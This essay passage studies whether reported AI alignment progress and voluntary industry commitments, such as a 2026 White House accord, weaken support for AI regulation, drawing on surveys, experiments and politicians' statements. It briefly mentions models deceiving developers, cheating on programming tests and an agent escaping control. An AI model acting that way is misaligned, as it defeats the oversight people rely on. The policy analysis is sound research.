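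In the solar geoengineering experiments, people read that a remedy might exist, but the researchers did not offer it as a policy to choose. In several of the nudge experiments, by contrast, everyone knew about the nudge, and support for the tax fell only among those who could choose the nudge. Similarly, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told people to suppose that companies were already taking a voluntary step. News of an alignment technique may therefore do little to reduce support for a law until somebody presents the technique to legislators as an alternative.

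### Alarming and comforting remedies

The type of remedy may also help explain the mixed results. If scientists are seriously considering spraying sulphur into the sky, the situation is probably grave. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Solar Climate Intervention* calls this an "awful action alert" and suggests that it could lead to greater efforts to cut emissions. A default energy plan gives no such warning. It makes the problem look manageable, and people can support it without giving anything up.

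This explanation is plausible but unproven. None of these experiments compared solar geoengineering with a nudge under the same conditions, and most of the better studies of solar geoengineering found no effect on policy support. The optimistic text also made a drastic remedy seem comforting, so people's impressions depend on who describes the remedy and how.

Most published alignment work is probably a comforting remedy. A technique that stops a chatbot from insulting people sounds like routine product improvement and requires nothing from voters. Like carbon removal, it is also supposed to address the source of the danger and not just the symptoms. A company that announces its most aligned model yet, without saying whether its methods will work on stronger systems, is giving the public something like the optimistic text about geoengineering.

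Some alignment work is more like solar geoengineering. Jan Leike's plan to have an AI system align its more powerful successors could seem desperate to an outsider, and someone who had never worried about AI might start to worry on hearing that researchers need such a plan. An experiment that shows a model deceiving its developers provides no remedy, so it is even less likely to reassure anyone.

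Crowding out may be weaker among voters than in the nudge experiments. A carbon tax raises people's bills, which gives them a motive to prefer something painless. The immediate costs of AI safety standards would fall mainly on a few large companies, and *Moderating spillover* suggests that people are less likely to abandon a policy when industry pays for it. Most voters will also never read about an alignment technique, whereas the researchers presented the remedy to every participant. Legislators may be more tempted than voters to rely on a technical fix, because they have to consider economic growth and competition with other countries, and the fix would spare them a difficult choice.

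If crowding out occurs, the experiment on correcting people's beliefs suggests a simple way to limit it. Researchers and companies could say how much of the danger a technique leaves in place whenever they announce it. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, similarly recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Stating the remaining danger is harder for AI than for energy, since nobody can calculate what share of the total risk a technique removes.

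### Why public opinion may not decide the matter

Almost all of this evidence comes from ordinary people answering surveys or spending small sums. Merk et al. warn that their result doesn't address whether geoengineering would lead policymakers or interest groups to do less about emissions. A government could delay action even if voters remained just as worried.

Politicians might also respond to complacency that doesn't exist. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a climate-disaster game in which some participants played citizens and others policymakers. The citizens did not reduce their efforts when geoengineering was available, but the policymakers partly expected them to. A legislator who wrongly assumes voters have stopped worrying about AI might give a safety bill lower priority, so step 4 could happen without steps 2 and 3.

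Wagner thinks public opinion matters much less than what vested interests want. In a 2019 article, Wagner and Merk predict that such interests "will surely exploit" solar geoengineering as another reason to do too little about emissions. An industry can use a remedy in lobbying without believing that it works or persuading most voters that it does. The industry only has to give legislators who already dislike a law a respectable reason to vote against it, and a survey of the public would not detect that.

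## What surveys show about trust, safeguards and support for AI restraint

Most research on attitudes to AI regulation is based on surveys of the public, though lobbyists may matter more than voters. The surveys are relevant to steps 2 and 3 of the argument, but they can't show what governments do in response, which is step 4.

### Trust and perceived risk in the United States

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three statements were about slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation, and three were about banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. Average support was 4.8 for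 slowing AI and 4.7 for the bans, both a little above the midpoint of 4.

The researchers measured perceived risk with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm future generations. They measured trust in AI companies by asking how much people trusted the companies, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions.

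The table shows how support differed between people one standard deviation apart in trust or perceived risk. The differences in support are also in standard deviations and are adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex and political orientation.

| Predictor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Trust in AI companies, allowing for perceived risk | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
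| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 |
| Trust in AI technologies, allowing for perceived risk | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |

People who perceived one standard deviation more risk (about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale) were about 0.8 points more supportive of slowing AI and almost one point more supportive of the bans.

People who trusted the companies were less keen to slow AI down, but the difference halved once Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk. Steps 2 and 3 would produce this pattern if trust made people think AI was less dangerous and so want less restraint. But the same pattern would appear if people already feared AI and that fear made them distrust the companies.

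The question about controlling future versions comes closest to measuring whether people think alignment is solved. The researchers averaged it with the other two questions, so their results don't show whether that belief predicts lower support for restraint. The data are public, so somebody could check this without a new survey.

### Perceived risk and trust in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7, and support was strong in every country.

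People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity, after adjustment for other characteristics. People in the middle scored lowest, 0.21 points below those who saw an opportunity. Someone who stopped seeing AI as a risk might therefore join either of two groups with different views on regulation. The middle group may also include many people with no firm opinion about AI.

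Trust in technology companies did not significantly predict support for regulation, though people with high trust were slightly more supportive, by 0.13 points. The difference from the American result may come from the questions asked. A person who trusts AI companies can agree that AI requires some regulation and still oppose slowing it down. The result suggests that trust does little to reduce support for regulation in general, but it doesn't show whether trust reduces support for a pause.

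Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, and either governments or technology companies would develop the rules. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. They also preferred governments to companies, but that gap was about a quarter as large.

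People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred that governments make the rules. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. People who trusted technology companies still leaned towards government rules, but less strongly than people who didn't. A good reputation might therefore help companies keep control of the rules, even where it doesn't persuade people that rules are unnecessary.

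In the same survey, people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job cared less about putting safety before innovation than people with none of these, by 8.5 percentage points. But they preferred government to company rules more strongly, by 8.6 points. Politicians and their advisers mostly come from the first group, so they may weigh safety less heavily than the average voter does, though the survey did not examine politicians separately.

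### Why the correlations do not show that good news lowers demand

Both surveys compare different people's opinions at one time, whereas the reassurance effect is a change in people's demands. As in the carbon-removal study, a third factor may explain the link, since people who distrust big business may both fear AI and want strict laws. People who already support a ban may also come to rate the danger higher to justify their position. In either case, lowering their estimate of the risk could leave their views on restraint unchanged.

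Even if perceived risk does cause support for restraint, the surveys don't show how much an alignment result would change perceived risk, so the reassurance effect could be very small despite a strong correlation. For example, if news of a result lowered perceived risk by a hypothetical 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, and the whole American correlation were causal, support for slowing AI would fall by about 0.09 points and support for the bans by about 0.12.

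The measures of risk are also broad, so a person who expects AI to harm them may be thinking of losing their job. A better-behaved model does not reduce that danger or reassure people who worry about it. It may increase the danger, because employers can use the model for more tasks. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko tested experimentally how information about jobs affects attitudes to regulation. According to Bullock and colleagues, messages about AI replacing workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

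### An experiment on safeguards

An experiment would avoid these problems. Nobody appears to have run one on how news of an alignment success affects support for restraint, but two experiments come fairly close.

The first comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 838 members of the American public and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Participants imagined that a technology company had an advanced AI project and that they themselves believed the AI had subjective experience, meaning it could perceive and feel things. Some read that the company had safeguards, some that it had none, and a comparison group read nothing about safeguards. All rated their support for the project from −2 to 2.

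Among the public, average support was 0.25 with safeguards and −0.70 without them. This large difference came almost entirely from telling people that there were no safeguards, which significantly reduced support compared with saying nothing. Telling them that there were some did not significantly increase it. Perhaps people assume that a company has safeguards unless they hear otherwise. If they make the same assumption about AI in general, they would learn little from another announcement of safety work, but a report that a company has neglected safety could change their minds.

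This experiment is only distantly related to the question about restraint. Its safeguards protected the AI from suffering but did not protect people from the AI. Participants also rated a single project rather than a law. Someone might approve of a careful company's project and still want a law requiring other companies to be equally careful, so a rise in approval would not have shown that political pressure had fallen.

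The survey's other questions suggest that many people want both safeguards and regulation. Among the public, 85% agreed that developers should introduce safeguards now against the risks of AI with subjective experience. 66% agreed that governments should regulate such AI now, but only 31% agreed that they should ban it. The AI researchers were more sceptical, with 41% in favour of regulation now and 40% against.

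### An experiment on good and bad news

The second experiment did measure support for regulation, but it was about AI's effects on the environment. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta surveyed 2,142 Americans in 2025. Some read that AI could save energy, for example by making buildings more efficient. Others read that AI consumes enormous amounts of energy, and a comparison group read neither. Respondents then rated AI's effect on the environment and their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, both on scales from −100 to 100.

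| Message | Change in belief that AI helps the environment | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | +20.5 | −4.2 |
| Bad news | −29.4 | +5.4 |

The paper's summary reports that good news lowered support for regulation, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), even on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.14. Bad news significantly increased support on the one-sided test (p = 0.027), but that result would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided test.

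Good news made people much more optimistic about AI and the environment, but support for regulation fell by about a fifth as much as optimism rose. The ratio for bad news was similar. If these estimates are roughly right, step 2 was strong for both messages and step 3 was weak. Support for regulation was about 42 in the comparison group, so it would have remained clearly positive after the good news.

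The bad news also made readers more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points, whereas the good news had no significant effect on that belief. Brodeur and colleagues caution that the bad news was broader. It was about AI as a whole, while the good news was mostly about making buildings efficient. Much alignment news is similarly narrow, so a report that a model now cheats less on programming tests may not change people's wider fears.

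The results may not carry over to restraint on advanced AI. Voters can judge whether saving energy is good, but few know what an alignment score means or whether it will apply to the next model. Environmental regulation also imposes much milder limits than a pause would. But news that AI might stay under human control would address the main reason some people want a pause, so it could affect them more than energy savings did here.

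### Polls on company proposals and government powers

Polls from 2026 show that Americans want legally binding safety measures and are wary of leaving safety to AI companies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the most detailed results, from an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute asked respondents to choose one policy from each pair.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
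|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

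Support for a ban on more powerful AI was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was mandatory standards. This shows how a moderate form of restraint can draw support away from a drastic one. Some people who chose standards may also have been willing to accept a ban, but they had to pick one. Because the standards were mandatory, the result doesn't show that voluntary commitments by companies would have the same effect.

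The wording probably favoured standards too. The institute described them as preventing AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control, while the no-regulation option left users responsible for any illegal activity. Few people would choose no regulation on those terms unless they strongly disliked government.

Most respondents also preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, but they were not told of any action companies had already taken. In the environmental experiments described earlier, officials and activists supported strict laws less when asked to suppose that a whole industry was already acting. The poll doesn't rule out the same reaction to a joint commitment by AI companies.

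Some of the strongest support was for restraint that would end once AI was safe. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. The ban on more powerful systems would also last only until research had proved them safe. Supporters of these conditions have good reason to drop their demand if they come to believe researchers have met them. That belief would be a false sense of security if the evidence did not support it. The poll included no question about what people would accept as proof.

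Other polls found similar support for government powers. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported in July that 80% of American adults would let the federal government block an AI system found to pose a risk. It also found that 89% supported making companies publish their safety-test results, and the same share supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. In a separate survey of more than 1,600 Americans, reported in Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, people trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe.

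That last result is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic's reputation has persuaded the public to let it regulate itself. But it compares Anthropic with the government, and a person can trust Anthropic less than the government while trusting it more than other AI companies. To show whether the reputation reduces demand for regulation, researchers would need to ask people about the same law with and without a description of the company's safety work.

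### The search for a trend since 2023

If visible alignment progress has reassured people, support for restraint might have fallen as that progress accumulated. Testing this requires answers to the same question from both 2023 and 2026, which the available polls don't include.

The AI Policy Institute commissioned a YouGov poll in August 2023 and ran its own in June 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and that 56% supported a federal agency to do it, with 14% opposed. In 2026, 62% chose government-led standards over company-led ones. Distrusting executives is different from preferring the government to them, so the fall from 82% to 62% is not evidence of growing trust. Someone who distrusts both could have said so in 2023 but had no such option in 2026.

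Questions about slowing AI down are just as hard to compare. The campaign group Public Citizen lists the 2023 poll, in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development, alongside an Ipsos survey from March 2026 in which 66% of Americans agreed that it needs to slow down. The six-point difference could come from the wording, or from surveying voters in one case and Americans in general in the other. In Tech Oversight Project's *Nationwide Survey* (2023), another early poll, 41% of 1,208 registered voters said that Congress should be the driving force behind AI policy. That result is also hard to compare with later polls, because the answer option included an argument for Congress that they did not repeat.

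Even if pollsters repeated the same question, it would be hard to isolate the reassurance effect. Between 2023 and 2026, alignment scores improved, but AI also became far more capable, and companies disclosed serious incidents. If support stayed the same, the good and bad news might have cancelled out, or people might have paid little attention to either. Support for restraint remained high in 2026 polls, so any reassurance effect has not been strong enough to persuade most Americans that regulation is unnecessary.

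### The missing experiment

An experiment on the reassurance effect would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly divide people into four groups, which would read about:

1. an alignment success, such as the improvement in audit scores in 2025
2. the same success, with a clear statement that it might not carry over to more powerful systems
3. an alignment failure, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control
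4. nothing about alignment

All four groups would then answer the same questions about risk and restraint. Comparing the first and fourth groups would show whether good news reduces support for restraint. If support fell less in the second group than in the first, stating the limits would be an easy way to reduce false reassurance. The third group's answers would show whether bad news has a stronger effect than good news, as the two most similar experiments tentatively suggest.

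A text about an alignment success also reminds people that AI might be dangerous, which could hide some of its reassuring effect. Researchers could add a fifth group that reads about the danger but not about any progress. Comparing the first group with the fifth would show the effect of the progress itself, while comparing the first with the fourth would show the effect of the news as a whole.

The questions should measure steps 2 and 3 separately. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has suitable questions for step 2, such as how far testing an AI system can eliminate flaws, prevent harmful uses and prevent unexpected outcomes. For step 3, people should say whether they support each of several laws, from compulsory testing to a ban, because asking about only one could miss a shift from drastic to moderate restraint. Offering them the chance to send a message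 to their representative would also show whether they cared enough to apply political pressure.

The main expense is recruiting participants. If 70% of people who read nothing support a pause, researchers need about 1,370 people per group, or roughly 5,500 for four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 68% would require about 8,400 per group. Brodeur and colleagues had five groups averaging about 430 people. On a yes-or-no question, a comparison of two groups that size could reliably detect only a fall of about nine points or more. A small study that found no effect could therefore easily have missed one large enough to matter in a close vote.

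Repeating the experiment with officials would provide more evidence about step 4, but officials are much harder to recruit. At the response rates Malhotra, Monin and Tomz got from officials, recruiting 5,500 would require inviting about 60,000 to 90,000. Researchers would need fewer if they asked each official's opinion before and after the text, as in the environmental experiments, because this removes much of the variation between people.

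## Safety techniques and voluntary commitments cited against AI laws

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence about officials is what politicians and policy writers have said while opposing particular AI laws. Some of them could stop a bill themselves, so their statements are relevant to step 4 as well as steps 2 and 3.

Someone who cites safety work against a law may have been persuaded by it, or may have already opposed the law and found the work useful. Checking whether they held the same view before the work appeared, and whether their argument would hold without it, helps distinguish the two. The record is also lopsided, because opponents of regulation have good reason to quote research that supports their case, while a legislator who stops worrying has no reason to announce it.

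### Two articles that cited alignment research

In October 2023, President Joe Biden was about to issue an executive order on AI, and there was talk of a new federal regulator. Stephen Kent, media director of the Consumer Choice Center, argued against creating one in a Washington Examiner article, *AI can be responsible without government intervention, new research shows*. He cited Anthropic's research on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a published list of principles. Kent liked that a user puzzled by one of Claude's answers could look up the principles behind it.

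Anthropic had surveyed 1,094 people about what those principles should be. At least 90% agreed that an AI should not make racist or sexist remarks, harm anyone or behave threateningly. Respondents split almost evenly on whether it should be completely uncensored. Kent concluded that Anthropic had tried harder than the White House to consult the public, and thought opinion was too divided to trust Congress with rules on what an AI may say.

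The survey could not support the headline because it measured what people wanted from a chatbot, not whether Claude behaved that way or whether companies would act responsibly without a regulator. Kent's other reasons had nothing to do with Anthropic: trust in the federal government had been below 30% since 2007, officials were still struggling to understand Amazon Prime, and competitors and customers would keep AI companies in check. Kent could have given these reasons if Anthropic had never published anything, so Kent probably used the research to support an existing position. Kent was also writing about bias and free speech, and never mentioned the danger of losing control of AI.

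Will Rinehart relies much more on alignment research in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (April 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Rinehart is replying to someone who feared that competition would make AI companies skimp on safety testing. Rinehart thinks competition has had the opposite effect, because companies that want to release new models need better tools for aligning them. The main evidence is the fall in misalignment scores that Jan Leike reported for 2025, which happened as models became more capable.

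Rinehart combines this with an older argument from Aaron Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety*. Wildavsky argues that people often can't know in advance which precautions will work, so a society becomes safer by trying things and correcting its mistakes. Rinehart infers that stopping AI development because the next step might be dangerous would keep people from learning how to manage that danger.

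Rinehart calls alignment "hard and incomplete", says that xAI has not shared in the other companies' progress, and warns that the trend may not continue in much more capable models. However, the article omits the limitation that worried Leike most, that people will eventually be unable to check what superhuman models produce. This omission is serious because people need to notice mistakes to learn from them.

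Rinehart had written about Wildavsky before and presents the scores as a sign that Wildavsky was right, so the scores probably strengthened an existing view. If models had become less aligned in 2025, Rinehart could still have made the same argument by saying that researchers needed to keep searching. But the claim that competition has improved safety depends on the scores, and they might persuade a reader who is undecided about a pause.

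They are much less useful against milder forms of restraint. A law requiring independent audits would add to the searching Rinehart recommends. Even a temporary slowdown might help if it let alignment researchers keep ahead of AI's growing abilities, which is the goal Rinehart sets at the end of the article.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including a promise to have their systems tested before release. If the commitments forestalled a law, there should be evidence that Congress lost interest in legislating or cited them as a reason to wait.

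Congress remained interested in AI. A bipartisan group of senators published a 31-page statement of principles in May 2024. A House task force began work in February 2024 and reported that December. The House Science Committee (2026) counted 66 findings and 89 recommendations in the task force's report. But these efforts did not lead to binding federal safety standards for advanced AI.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had set up the task force. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), he said so little came of it because consensus was hard to find in Congress and within the industry, and because AI had changed so quickly that much of the work was obsolete. He didn't mention the 2023 commitments, although he was announcing a new set of voluntary commitments at the time. If he thought the earlier ones had made a law unnecessary,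 he could easily have said so then.

The commitments did not satisfy the Biden administration either. It had presented them as something companies could do immediately while it worked on regulation. At the end of October, it issued the executive order that Kent was worried about, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

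The commitments may still have had some effect. Without them, a few more members of Congress might have insisted on a law in 2023 or 2024. But as with the Clinton energy tax, the fact that voluntary measures existed and a law did not pass is very weak evidence that one caused the other.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 shows that the lack of a law can also weaken a voluntary commitment. The pause commitment was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises first published in September 2023. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards, and it would pause if it could not do so in time.

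Anthropic had hoped these thresholds would also help it win over governments and other companies (Anthropic, 2026). Once a model crossed one, Anthropic could publish the evidence and argue that everyone should act. In practice, the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing the tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and more thorough laboratory studies took so long that newer models had appeared by the time they finished.

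Anthropic gave this ambiguity as one reason for changing the policy, along with an "anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements alone. The economic model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett predicts that companies will retreat in this way when a campaign for a law becomes less likely. Anthropic's change is not a clean test of the model, because the company also faced pressure from competitors.

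While the commitment lasted, it may have reassured people more than it should have. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, say many people seem to have thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Anyone who had missed the footnote had a false sense of security about the promise, however well they understood the technology. Williams and Freund don't say whether any legislators thought the commitment was binding.

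The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to pay for expensive safeguards or even pause. Williams and Freund point out that this could have led to a misleading picture of the risk. They initially disliked the new version, but came to think it was better for the company to be honest about what it would do than to make a promise it wouldn't keep.

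Williams and Freund also recognise a loss from the change, since an actual pause by Anthropic would have credibly signalled serious danger and could have galvanised others to act. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. Voluntary action that requires a large sacrifice from a company might therefore increase political pressure, while a promise that requires little reduces it. This is a guess, because Williams and Freund thought even before the change that Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

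Anthropic also gave supporters of regulation a good argument by abandoning the commitment. If one company can't be careful when its competitors aren't, only a rule that covers all of them will work. Williams and Freund say Anthropic's reasoning implies that it should campaign harder for such rules.

### Speaker Johnson's case for self-regulation

In September 2026, after a series of AI safety incidents and calls from company leaders for slower development, members of Congress urged Speaker Johnson to bring the House back for a vote on AI. Johnson largely controlled what the House voted on, so his reasons matter more than a newspaper columnist's.

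On 13 September Johnson told television interviewers that Congress should resist imposing an emergency moratorium. Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, reports that he argued companies could halt their work whenever they liked, understood the technology better than Congress did, and disagreed about what the rules should be. He also worried about losing ground to China. Johnson accepted that AI needed some guardrails and said he would recall the House "if we had a solution".

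Two days later he said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He also said warnings that AI could wipe out humanity were overstated. On the morning of 29 September, before a White House meeting between Trump and AI executives, he said of the guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary." He added that the executives could "see the handwriting on the wall" and wanted to assure investors, consumers and the public that they would build AI safely. He also expected existing product-liability law to keep companies in check, as Stan (2026) reports in *'I hope it's voluntary'*.

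In these interviews Johnson trusted the companies' expertise but did not cite an alignment technique or a test result as grounds for his confidence. The companies' safety staff may have contributed to that trust, but nothing he said shows it. The companies were warning about their own products, and Johnson replied that they should slow down themselves if they were so concerned.

After the meeting he sounded more reassured by safety work. He described the companies as "fiercely dedicated" to safe products and said that safety innovation continues when AI innovation continues, which resembles Rinehart's argument. By then, however, he had opposed a moratorium for more than two weeks and had urged the White House to hold the meeting. His preference for self-regulation therefore did not come from the companies' new voluntary commitments, which he had wanted and helped to bring about.

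Here, a politician who didn't want to pass a law encouraged the companies to make promises, whereas companies usually make them on their own to forestall a law. Their commitments then gave him something to announce while Congress did nothing.

### What the White House meeting produced

The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, outside evaluations, and a board committee at each company to review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing them.

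The accord is about as close as AI has come to the kind of industry-wide promises that Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found reduced officials' support for strict laws. But the signatories did not present it as a permanent substitute for legislation. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start.

Several AI safety bills were under discussion in Congress at the time. The table gives the main ones and how far they had got.

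| Sponsors | Main provisions | Position at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Large developers must publish frameworks that cover catastrophic risk; states lose the power to regulate AI development for three years | Too little support for a vote |
| Representatives Lieu and Moran | Powerful models need a "kill switch"; the Department of Homeland Security can order shutdowns | Too little support for a vote |
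| Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Sponsors had asked leaders for a vote |
| Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar (draft) | Developers have a duty to design against catastrophic risk; the government can block unsafe models; federal law overrides state AI laws | Talks at a standstill |
| Senators Warner and Schatz | A safety board sets enforceable standards and gets access to new models at least 45 days before release | Blocked by Cruz |

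The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft was the most likely to advance, since John Thune led the Senate's Republican majority and Ted Cruz chaired the committee responsible. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. The negotiators were also arguing about who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). One idea was to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

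The Senate talks had stopped before the companies signed anything. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published early on 29 September, hours before the White House meeting, reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the bill, so his committee could consider it only after the election. Participants may have known that a voluntary agreement was coming, because the press had reported plans for the meeting the week before, but their disagreement was already public by 11 September.

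Senator Mark Warner tried to pass his own bill the same day by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz said the bill would give the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that it did not deal with the growing number of different state laws, and that the United States was in a race with China. He did not argue that the companies were already handling the problem.

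Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, saw the companies' self-regulation as a reason to pass it. He asked whether businesses heading for the biggest share sales in history would really regulate themselves when they could instead maximise the value of those sales.

### Whether the accord reduced the pressure

The accord did not quiet Democrats' demands for regulation in the weeks that followed. In October, Democratic leaders of House committees asked five companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had acted in unintended ways. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, they planned bills to require independent testing of advanced AI and to clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

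AI regulation became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. In a letter to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, Senator Hickenlooper (2026) asked for a plan that the new majority leader could begin on the first day. He also asked the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI without human direction. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes Democrats debating how to put guardrails in place quickly. Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026) reports that Van Hollen's answer to Hickenlooper included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies.

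Investors don't seem to have thought the accord settled the matter either. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared the new Congress would slow AI development. They also worried that the companies' enormous spending would not pay off, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the prospect of new laws.

This is reasonable evidence that the accord did not end the political pressure, but much weaker evidence that it had no effect. Democrats had just won an election, hacking incidents kept AI in the news, and demand might have been even stronger without the accord. Republicans are a better test than Democrats because more of them were undecided or opposed, and several had said that any rules should start with the industry.

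### Other explanations for the lack of a law

Competition with China was the reason Johnson and Cruz gave most consistently. It explains their opposition to a moratorium well, because someone who thinks falling behind China is a disaster will oppose a pause even if alignment research is going badly. It explains the failure to require tests less convincingly, because tests might delay American companies by a few weeks without ending their lead. Cruz still used the argument against Warner's bill, which would not have stopped development.

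Trump's opposition was a larger obstacle. He called fears about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds majority in each chamber, so a bill he disliked needed far more support than any of these had. When reporters asked why they should trust technology executives to regulate themselves, Trump replied that the executives were "outstanding people" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen. He used voluntary safety work to defend a position he already held for other reasons.

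The election calendar also made a law unlikely in September. Congress was about to leave Washington until after the election, and by the middle of the month the window to act before then was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, said he didn't expect a vote, citing the lack of time and other priorities. But the calendar can't explain why no law passed in 2025 or early 2026. Cruz had scheduled a committee session on AI before the August break and then cancelled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

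The effect of lobbying is harder to assess. According to Stan's account of the Senate draft, a lobbyist was involved in the negotiations. This shows that the industry had access but doesn't show what it asked for. AI companies were also divided, because some of their leaders were calling for slower development. Lobbying could have contributed, without any public record, to the arguments over who should run the tests.

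Each of these explanations could account for the failure of the September bills without the accord, and the main disagreements all existed before the companies signed it. The accord was therefore at most a minor cause. It may become more important in 2027, when opponents of a new bill can say that companies are already doing much of what it would require. Some commentators have welcomed the accord as an alternative to legislation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

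### Newsom's veto of a California safety bill

Politicians can also use the worry about a false sense of security to argue against a law. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by large AI models. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and to be able to shut down models they controlled. Developers could also have been liable for certain harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

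In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, so the bill "could give the public a false sense of security". Critics apply the same reasoning to alignment research when they argue that visible progress can mislead.

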